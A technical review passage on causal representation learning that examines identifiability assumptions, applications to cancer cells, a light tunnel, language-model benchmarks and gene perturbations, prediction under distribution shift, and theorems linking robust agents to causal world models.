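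$$\delta < \frac{\text{smallest gap between eigenvalues}}{2\kappa}.$$

For example, if the observation has probability 0.2 in healthy patients and 0.6 in ill ones, and $\kappa = 2$, the threshold is 0.1. Below the threshold, Li and colleagues claim to recover the latent variables exactly as a group, up to an invertible transformation. Above it, they bound the error by a quantity proportional to the violation.

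The exact result usually does not apply to this model because its latent variables are continuous. If the severity of a disease varies continuously, the probability of an observation normally does too, so the smallest gap is zero. No violation is then small enough for the exact result, and only the approximate bound applies. The theory also requires the latent variables to be independent in order to separate them, so it does not cover causal links between them.

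### Lung-cancer cells

Squires and colleagues applied their method for linear models to 90,000 cells from a lung-cancer cell line. The cells overproduced mutated versions of KRAS, a gene that can drive cancer. Each of the 83 mutations served as an environment, and cells with the normal gene supplied the observational data. If the cells were evenly divided, each version of the gene would have about 1,070 cells.

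To test the method on realistic effects, Squires and colleagues fitted a model to data for ten high-impact mutations and 100 genes. They set the smallest weights to zero, treated the result as the truth and simulated between one million and 100 million samples from it. The method recovered the model at these sizes, but the smallest is over 900 times the number of real cells per mutation, or about 85 times if the million samples were split across all 11 environments. The test included no smaller sizes, so it does not show the sample size at which the method starts to fail. The simulated data also satisfied every assumption exactly, unlike the real data.

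Squires and colleagues then ran the method on the real data for all 83 mutations and 83 genes. Each precision matrix has 3,486 distinct entries, which they estimated from about 1,070 cells. The algorithm assumes that there are as many latent variables as mutations and that each mutation has a different target. These assumptions are hard to believe for 83 versions of one gene, some of which change the same position in the protein.

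The resulting graph is somewhat biologically plausible. Five mutations at G12 and G13, two positions where mutations are known to drive cancer, acted on highly connected latent variables. When Squires and colleagues computed the latent variables for 589 lung-cancer patients, five of the variables were associated with survival, but only one of these was the target of a mutation at G12 or G13. An association with survival can show that a combination of genes is medically informative, but it does not test whether the causal arrows are correct. The researchers call the output "exploratory".

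### A physical system with known causes

With cells, nobody knows the true latent variables. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) avoided this problem in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* by running their test on a light tunnel. A lamp with red, green and blue LEDs shines through two rotating polarisers towards a camera. The three brightness levels and two polariser angles are the latent variables, and the images and sensor readings are the observed ones. The researchers set the latent variables themselves, so they could check every answer against the true values.

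They tested three methods. For the first, the contrastive method of Buchholz and colleagues, which allows general nonlinear mixing, they drew the five latent variables from a linear Gaussian model, as the method's theorem requires, and collected 10,000 images without interventions and 10,000 for an intervention on each variable. The second method, by Yao and colleagues, compares different sets of measurements that share some causes. The third, CITRIS, uses time series with known intervention targets.

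For comparison, Gamella and colleagues replaced the tunnel with a simulator that produces similar images without noise. The table shows averages over five runs.

| Method and measure | Real tunnel | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive: correlation with true variables | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Contrastive: errors in the graph | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS: variation explained in the matching variable ($R^2$) | 0.09 | 0.12 |
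| CITRIS: highest $R^2$ for a variable that should not match | 0.62 | 0.64 |

Five variables can have only ten links between them, so 7.6 errors make the contrastive graph useless. Its arrows also changed from run to run. The experiment had as many environments as the theorem requires, so a lack of interventions did not cause these errors.

Gamella and colleagues attribute the failure to noise in the mixing. The lamp flickers, the sensors add errors, and the polariser angles change the strength of both effects at the camera. The contrastive method must detect how each intervention changed the latent distribution, and noise may hide those changes. The explanation is plausible, but the simulator could differ from the tunnel in other ways. Adding realistic noise to the simulated images would test the explanation more directly.

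The multiview method recovered the lamp's colours but failed to extract the polariser angles from the images, even though one of its inputs was an almost perfect measurement of the angle. The images did contain this information, because an ordinary network trained with the correct answers could extract it. The multiview method and CITRIS performed about as badly on the simulated data as on the real data, so noise alone cannot explain their failures. Gamella and colleagues suspect a combination of violated assumptions and poor optimisation, but they cannot rule out too little data.

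The tunnel tests only the mixing function. The researchers generated the latent variables from their own causal model, so the results cannot show whether real latent variables follow such models.

### Language models as environments

*Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) applies the theory of general environments to language models. Developers often train a base model further, which produces many variants. The paper treats each base model as an environment, each variant as a sample, and the variant's scores on six benchmarks as the observed variables. The data came from a public leaderboard with 4,576 models, and Jin and colleagues worked out the base model for 3,360 of them.

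The assumption of a shared mixing function is partly testable here. Three latent dimensions explained about 97% of the variation in scores, so each base model's variants should occupy the same three-dimensional space. Five of the eight most common base models passed this check. The researchers dropped the other three, and then a fourth because the rest fitted better without it. The final environments were Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B.

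In the graph they found, general ability affects instruction following, and both affect advanced mathematics directly. Their measure of misfit was 0.04, meaning that in the worst environment, an average of 4% of each noise term's variance came from sources that should have been separate. The fit is less impressive than it looks, because the model imposes only nine constraints with three latent variables and four environments, and the algorithm tries all 1,296 ways of matching the noise terms and keeps the best.

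The surrounded-node ambiguity is a bigger difficulty, because it means the scores determine how a causal weight differs between base models, but not its size or sign. Jin and colleagues settled this by choosing the version of each variable that best matched a single benchmark. The environments also vary little. A variable with two parents needs at least three environments with clearly different weights, but the weights on the arrows into mathematics are similar for the two Llama models and similar for the two Qwen models.

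Jin and colleagues could test one arrow by experiment. They trained four base models on instructions from IFEval, the instruction-following benchmark, and measured the effect on the mathematics benchmark. The last column of the table is the change in the instruction-following variable multiplied by its fitted weight on mathematics. All scores are percentages.

| Base model | Instruction following | Mathematics | Gain in mathematics implied by the fitted weights |
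|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12 to 50 | 5 to 5 | about 9 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33 to 50 | 23 to 28 | about 11 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36 to 55 | 29 to 32 | about 11 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16 to 63 | 13 to 12 | not in the fitted model |

Performance at mathematics improved for both Qwen models, but by less than half the implied amount, and did not improve for Llama. Training on the benchmark's own instructions may have raised the score more than the underlying ability, which would explain part of the gap. The developers' instruction-tuned variants of all four base models did better at mathematics, but their training probably included much else.

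In a 2025 blog post about the study, Jin and colleagues report a further check with two more base models. The instruction-following and mathematics variables stayed much the same. The first variable became a trade-off between general reasoning and instruction following, so the arrow from general ability to instruction following is the less reliable one.

Other work on benchmarks casts doubt on the assumption of noise-free linear mixing. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points to evidence that linear functions predict benchmark scores poorly and proposes a logistic relationship instead. It also treats model size as a common cause of all capabilities. Jin and colleagues largely avoid this confounding by comparing variants of the same base model. *AI Cartography* (2026) reports substantial non-random error in leaderboard scores under every latent structure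 it assumed. Such error could be mistaken for a latent capability, and adding more models would not average it out.

### Newer gene-perturbation studies

Experiments that switch genes on or off in single cells come closest to the setting the theory assumes. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* that such experiments rarely meet the requirement to change every latent variable. They cite a widely used data set with about 284 perturbations and 19,264 genes, but these numbers do not prove the point, because the requirement applies to latent variables, not genes. If the cells had 100 latent programmes, 284 perturbations might change them all. But nobody knows how many programmes there are or which ones each perturbation changes, so the requirement cannot be tested.

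PerturbedVAE divides the latent variables into a block that responds to perturbations and a block that does not, and looks for causal structure only in the first. To keep the second block stable, it pairs each perturbed cell with an untreated cell and penalises differences between their background variables. But these are different cells, so their background variables should differ even if the perturbation has no effect on them. The penalty therefore also discourages the model from representing natural variation between cells. Requiring the background variables to have the same distribution in perturbed and untreated cells would avoid this.

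Jiang and colleagues report better predictions than earlier methods, especially for unseen combinations of perturbations. As with the earlier predictions for gene pairs, this does not show that the model found the true latent variables. They also compared representations by testing how well a simple classifier could use each one to identify the perturbation a cell had received. Three large models pretrained on single-cell data did worse than principal component analysis, a simple method that keeps the directions of greatest variation. Their general-purpose training apparently made the effects of perturbations harder to detect.

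Other studies add biological structure. *Interpretable Causal Representation Learning for Biological Data in the Pathway Space* (2025) uses known biological pathways to make the latent variables easier to interpret. *Learning Latent Dynamical Causal Processes for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction* (2026) models how the latent variables change over time, although each cell is measured at only one time point. Its identifiability result depends on further assumptions about those dynamics, which the paper describes as a limitation inherent to the field.

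The table sets out how the main assumptions fare in each application.

| Data | Met | Broken | Untestable or untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung-cancer cells | observational data available | noise-free measurement | linear mixing; a separate latent target for each mutation |
| Light tunnel, contrastive method | linear Gaussian latent model; one intervention per variable | noise-free mixing | whether natural latent variables follow such a model |
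| Language models | shared three-dimensional space, after selection | exact linear mixing; fully independent noise terms | same causal graph for every base model |
| Gene perturbations | untreated cells and perturbation labels available | noise-free measurement | an intervention on every latent variable |

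## Whether identified variables predict well under distribution shift

The models of gene perturbations predicted well without any proof that they had found the true latent variables. The opposite can happen too: a learner can recover every latent variable exactly and still predict badly in a new environment. A guarantee of good predictions there needs three separate claims:

- Recovery: the learner has found the latent variables, up to a stated ambiguity.
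- Stability: the variables that the predictor uses have the same relation to the label in the new environment as in training.
- Accuracy: the predictor's error is small for the values that occur in the new environment.

The identifiability theorems establish only recovery. They concern the distribution of the measurements $X$, and no label appears in them.

A predictor can fail under distribution shift even when the latent variables are recovered perfectly. In the earlier example with a stable cause $Z_1$ of the label and an effect $Z_2$ of varying strength $g$, least squares fitted to the exact values of both at $g = 1$ fails at $g = -1$. Using only causes of the label does not guarantee stable prediction either. If $Y = bZ_1 + U$, and $b$ is 1 in one cell line and 0.2 in another, $Z_1$ causes the label in both, but its relation to the label differs between them.

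The accuracy claim can fail even when the other two hold. Suppose the label equals $Z_1$ but is capped at 1, and the training data contain only values of $Z_1$ below 1. The mechanism never changes, but a linear model fitted to these data predicts 3 when $Z_1 = 3$, although the true label is 1. A stable predictor can also be much less accurate than one that happens to suit the environment. At $g = 10$, predicting from $Z_1$ alone gives an error of 1, while the best predictor based on both features gives an error of about 0.01.

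### When disentangling makes no difference

With linear mixing, $Z = B^{+}X$, where $B^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $B$. A linear predictor that uses all the latent variables is then also a linear predictor based on the measurements:

$$w^{\top}Z = (w^{\top}B^{+})X.$$

The reverse holds too, so least squares gives the same predictions from $X$ as from $Z$. If the laboratory measures $X_1 = Z_1 + Z_2$ and $X_2 = Z_1 - Z_2$, the predictor $\tfrac12 Z_1 + \tfrac12 Z_2$ equals $\tfrac12 X_1$, and it fails in the same way at $g = -1$.

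If the label has a stable linear relation to the full set of latent variables, ordinary regression on $X$ is enough. It needs no interventions and only one environment, provided all the latent variables vary there. Disentangling matters when the learner wants to leave some variables out, usually because their relation to the label changes across environments. The learner can't identify those variables from recovery alone and also needs labels from different environments, though two environments can be enough.

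Leaving variables out also saves labels. With $n$ labelled samples, label noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and zero-mean variables, the average extra error of least squares in a new environment is about

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_{\text{train}}^{-1}\Sigma_{\text{test}}\big),$$

where the two matrices are the covariances of the variables in the regression. Without a shift this is $d\sigma^2/n$, so a learner that knows which one of 100 latent variables matters needs about a hundredth as many labels. A mere change of coordinates leaves the trace as it was and saves nothing.

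Weaker grades of recovery can be enough for prediction. Suppose the label depends only on arrest, $Z_2$, but with soft interventions the learner recovers only $W_2 = Z_2 + 0.5Z_1$, where $Z_1$ is stress. A prediction from $W_2$ alone would also depend on stress, but a regression on both $W_2$ and $Z_1$ can subtract it, because $Z_2 = W_2 - 0.5Z_1$. In linear models, if each recovered variable is mixed only with its own ancestors, a predictor that uses the label's causes and all their ancestors does as well with the recovered variables as with the true ones.

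### How recovery errors grow with the shift

With finite samples, the recovered variables are $\hat Z = (I + E)Z$ for some error matrix $E$. Let $\epsilon$ be the norm of $E$, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. A predictor with weights $w$ then changes by $w^{\top}EZ$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\big[(w^{\top}\hat Z - w^{\top}Z)^2\big] \;\le\; \|w\|^2\,\epsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\|Z\|^2.$$

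The last factor depends on the new environment. The training data can make $\epsilon$ small, but they do not limit how large the latent variables become after the shift.

Suppose the learner has recovered $Z_1 + 0.1Z_2$ instead of $Z_1$ and uses it with a coefficient of 1. Then $\epsilon = 0.1$, and the average squared difference between the two predictions is $0.01(2g^2 + 1)$.

| Environment | Error with $Z_1$ | Error with $Z_1 + 0.1Z_2$ | Squared difference in predictions | Bound on the difference |
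|---|---|---|---|---|
| $g = 1$ (training) | 1 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| $g = 2$ (training) | 1 | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| $g = -1$ | 1 | 1.23 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| $g = -10$ | 1 | 5.01 | 2.01 | 2.02 |

The error at $g = -10$ rises by 4.01, about twice the squared difference, because the 10% of $Z_2$ mixed into the variable is correlated with the label's noise. The bound still applies, so the root-mean-square error can rise by at most $\|w\|\,\epsilon\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\|Z\|^2}$. The contaminated variable predicts better than the true one in both training environments, so a learner that checks its predictions on held-out training data would select the contaminated variable.

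A sample size that guarantees accurate latent variables therefore guarantees accurate predictions only for shifts up to a certain size. From $g = -1$ to $g = -10$, the second moment of $Z$ rises from 4 to 202. Keeping the bound at the same level then takes about 50 times as much data if $\epsilon$ falls as $n^{-1/2}$, and about 2,550 times as much if it falls as $n^{-1/4}$, the kernel rate of Acartürk and colleagues. Poor conditioning further increases the amount of data needed. If the learner computes $\hat Z$ from an estimated mixing matrix $\hat B$, then $E = \hat B^{+}(B - \hat B)$, so $\epsilon$ can be as large as the error in $\hat B$ divided by the smallest singular value of $\hat B$.

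### Predicting the effect of unseen interventions

Some theorems do cover prediction outside the training range, at the price of an assumption about how the shift acts. Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation*, consider actions $A$, such as drug doses, that influence the latent variables:

$$Z = M_0A + V, \qquad X = f(Z), \qquad Y = \ell(Z) + U.$$

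The task is to estimate the average label at a dose outside the limited range covered by the data. The function $\ell$ can be nonlinear, and the noise terms $V$ and $U$ may depend on each other, so $Z$ and $Y$ may have hidden common causes. The effect of $A$ on $Z$ must be linear. There must be at least as many action variables as latent ones, $A$ must be independent of the noise, and $V$ must be able to take any value.

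Regressing the label on the dose does not work. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that two models of this form can agree on the average label at every training dose and disagree at others. Their method uses the measurements as well:

1. Train an encoder, a function of $X$ that keeps all the information in $Z$, so that its average output is linear in the dose.
2. Regress the encoder's output on the dose. The residuals estimate $V$.
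3. Fit the label as the sum of a function of the encoder's output and a function of the residuals, which absorbs the hidden common causes.
4. For a new dose, compute the average output from the linear fit, add the observed residuals, and average the fitted labels.

Under smoothness conditions, the requirement in step 1 holds exactly when the encoder recovers $Z$ up to an affine map. This is enough because the function fitted in step 3 can undo any affine map. The encoder does not have to separate the latent variables from one another, and the method does not require a latent causal graph.

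A simple example shows where the extrapolation comes from. Let $Z = A + V$ with standard Gaussian $V$, let $\ell(z) = z^2$, and let the training doses be uniform between $-1$ and $1$, measured from some standard dose. The average label at dose $a$ is $a^2 + 1$. At dose 3, half the cells have $Z > 3$. About 0.4% of the training cells do too, because their $V$ is large, so the learner has seen labels for such latent values even though the dose is new. With unlimited data this works for every dose, but at dose 6 half the cells have $Z > 6$, compared with only about one in 37 million training cells.

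Linearity is the assumption most likely to fail. If the drug's effect levels off at dose 1, the training data look the same as they would under a linear effect, but the method predicts an average label of 10 at dose 3 when the true average is 2.

In simulations with 10,000 observations, Saengkyongam and colleagues trained on actions between $-1$ and 1 and tested on actions between $-3$ and $-1$, with two, four and ten latent variables. Their method had a much lower error than a neural network that predicted the label from the action, and did about as well as a version that received the true latent variables. In a one-dimensional test, it extrapolated almost perfectly when the training actions ranged from $-1.2$ to 1.2 and less well when the range was narrower. The simulated actions had linear effects, so these experiments confirm the theorem but don't show how often real interventions satisfy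 its assumptions.

### When agreement on seen conditions extends to unseen ones

Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, give an exact condition for a broad class of models. Each condition $a$, which could be an environment, a dose or an intervention, determines a distribution of the latent variables, and the mixing is the same throughout. Their central quantity is the log-density ratio between a condition and a reference condition $a_0$:

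$$\Delta_a(z) = \log p(z \mid a) - \log p(z \mid a_0).$$

If two models give the same distribution of measurements in every training condition, an invertible map $\tau$ links their latent variables, and the ratios satisfy $\Delta'_a(z) = \Delta_a(\tau(z))$. Yi and colleagues prove that the two models also give the same distribution in an unseen condition if and only if this equation holds there with the same $\tau$.

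Identifiability alone does not extend this agreement to unseen conditions. If each condition has its own free parameters, the training data do not constrain those of an unseen condition, no matter how well the learner knows the latent variables. Some assumption must link the unseen conditions to the seen ones. Yi and colleagues analyse a version in which $\Delta_a$ is a linear function of a known description of the condition, plus a constant. Agreement then extends to every condition whose description is a weighted sum of the training descriptions, where the weights add up to 1 and may be negative.

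Suppose a drug shifts the mean of Gaussian latent variables in proportion to the dose. Since $5 = 5 \times 1 - 4 \times 0$, doses 0 and 1 determine dose 5:

$$p(x \mid 5) \;\propto\; \frac{p(x \mid 1)^5}{p(x \mid 0)^4}.$$

Estimation errors grow with distance from the observed doses here too. If the estimate of $p(x \mid 1)$ is 1% too high at some $x$, the numerator is about 5% too high at dose 5 and 64% too high at dose 50. The assumed relationship between dose and the means also has to be right. If the means shift in proportion to $\log(1 + \text{dose})$, dose 5 has about 2.6 times the effect of dose 1, instead of the 5 times implied by a linear shift. Data from doses 0 and 1 fit both assumptions perfectly, but data from a third dose would distinguish them.

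If ten drugs affect the log-density only individually and in pairs, data from 56 conditions (the untreated cells, the ten single drugs and the 45 pairs) determine the distribution for all 1,024 combinations. For interventions on separate latent variables, the log-ratios add, which gives the formula that Varici and colleagues used for gene pairs.

Yi and colleagues assume that the latent distributions in all conditions have positive density on the same set. This excludes do-interventions, which fix a variable at a constant, so their results do not extend the logarithmic guarantee of Lee and colleagues to unseen do-interventions. Their results also concern the distribution of the measurements, so predicting a separate label still requires a stable relation between that label and the latent variables.

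### A bound based on the nearest training environment

In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, Behnam and Wang (2026) propose a bound for new environments that does not require knowing how the label and the features are causally related. Their method, SaCRL, considers three distributions that may be stable across environments: that of the features given the label, that of the label given the features, and that of the features alone. It measures how badly a representation violates each kind of stability and puts the most weight on the one the representation violates least.

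The bound on the error in a test environment is

$$R_{\text{test}} \;\le\; \max_{e}\hat R_e + L_w\, d(\text{test}, \text{train}) + \xi_n.$$

The first term is the worst training error. $L_w$ limits how steeply the predictor can respond to its features, and $\xi_n$ covers sampling error and any remaining violation of stability. The distance $d$ is the largest difference between the causal mechanisms of the test environment and those of the *nearest* training environment.

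This bound provides little information for large shifts. The distance does not depend on the representation, so the bound gives a predictor that uses only stable features the same penalty as an equally steep one that uses unstable features. In the opening example, the error of $Z_1$ stays at 1 whatever $g$ is, but a bound of this form would still add a penalty for the change in $g$. More samples reduce $\xi_n$ but not the penalty. More environments reduce the penalty only if one of them is close to the test environment.

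The derivation also has a gap because Behnam and Wang bound the change in the representation by a constant $C_\phi$ times the distance, then drop the constant in the next line. In the usual norm for differences between conditional distributions, the distance cannot exceed 2. But if a shift moves the mean of a hidden common cause from 0 to 100, and the recovered variable contains 10% of it, the squared error rises by 100. The bound needs $C_\phi$ to allow for such an increase, but the penalty may then be so large that the bound is useless. For a loss between 0 and 1, this happens once the penalty exceeds 1. They also claim in a corollary that the test error converges to that of the best stable representation, but their proof treats the upper bound as the error itself.

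The experiments are more encouraging than the bound, with reservations. In the coloured-digits test, a digit's colour matched its class 90% and 80% of the time in the two training environments and 10% of the time in the test environment. In each of the other three data sets, images are grouped by style or source, and the learner trains on three groups and is tested on the fourth. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

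| Method | Coloured digits | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 27.2 | 62.2 | 74.3 | 56.5 |
| IRM | 21.3 | 62.2 | 74.5 | 56.1 |
| SaCRL | 45.2 | 64.3 | 78.7 | 59.6 |

SaCRL had the highest accuracy in every column, but guessing would score about 50% on the coloured digits, which have only two classes. For the image collections, the researchers kept a pretrained network fixed and trained only the layers on top. When they trained the whole network on one of the PACS splits, SaCRL scored 95.0% and ordinary training 95.1%. They also chose the strength of the stability penalty by accuracy in the test environment, which a real learner could not do. On PACS, their statistical test rejected all three kinds of stability in every split, so the theory does not explain the improvement there.

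### Whether robust agents must learn a causal model

The results so far concern whether causal knowledge leads to robust predictions. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a converse, that an agent making near-optimal decisions under a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment.

The shifts are local interventions, which change a variable's value by a fixed rule regardless of the other variables, such as setting it to a constant, adding 3 to it, or flipping a yes to a no. They also include every random mixture of these interventions. The agent is told which shift has occurred and decides without further training. Its regret is the utility it loses compared with the best decision rule for that shift. If its regret is zero for every shift, its decisions determine the causal graph and joint distribution of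 all the variables that affect its utility, including ones it never observes. This holds for almost all environments in which the best decision depends on the distribution. The exceptions are finely tuned, such as an environment where a variable changes only the variance of the utility.

The proof finds the mixtures of interventions at which the agent switches its guess. Suppose the agent must guess whether a cell will stop growing (arrest) and scores 1 for a correct guess. Let $q$ be the probability of arrest when an intervention turns the stress programme on. The mixture turns stress on with probability $r$ and otherwise prevents arrest. Arrest then has probability $rq$, so an optimal agent switches its guess when $rq = \tfrac12$. If it switches at $r = 0.625$, then $q = 0.8$. Repeating this with stress turned off gives a second probability of arrest, and if the two differ, stress causes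 arrest.

An agent that is only nearly optimal reveals less about the causal model. With a regret of up to 0.1, the agent in this example might switch anywhere between $r = 0.56$ and $r = 0.69$, so the estimate of $q$ could fall anywhere between 0.73 and 0.89. If stress raised the probability of arrest only from 0.75 to 0.8, the agent's decisions might not reveal the link. Richens and Everitt prove that for small regrets, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the regret, and that the recovered graph can miss weak links. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough for low regret.

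When the environments are too few to identify a causal relation that the best decision depends on, no training method can guarantee near-optimal decisions under every shift. For example, suppose $X$ and $Y$ each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8, and the training data come from one Gaussian environment. Setting $X$ to 5 moves the average of $Y$ to 4 if $X$ causes $Y$, but leaves it at 0 if $Y$ causes $X$. The training data are identical in the two cases, so any prediction is at least 2 away from the correct average in one of them.

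Low regret is a much stronger requirement than a stable error, though. The predictor that uses only $Z_1$ has the same error for every $g$, but its regret at $g = 10$ is 0.99. It is therefore not robust by Richens and Everitt's definition, so their theorem does not imply that building it required a full causal model. The theorem also requires robustness to interventions on all the relevant variables. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that is robust to fewer shifts to have learned some causal relations but not the whole model.

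The proofs cover only tasks in which the agent's decision does not affect its environment, such as prediction. Richens and Everitt expect the result to hold more widely, and *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a later paper that, judging by its title, reaches the same conclusion for tasks where decisions do affect the environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a similar theorem for agents that can pursue many goals. It contrasts such results with older theorems by Savage and others, which can assign beliefs and preferences even to an agent that acts at random, and so cannot show what the agent has learned.

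An agent has learned a causal model, in this sense, if an observer could reconstruct the model from the agent's decisions. The agent need not have received a graph or store one in a recognisable form. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compared models with and without the correct graph. Both had the same error under distribution shift when the learner observed everything. The graph helped when the learner observed only part of the environment, because it limited how far errors spread, and when the layout of the environment changed.
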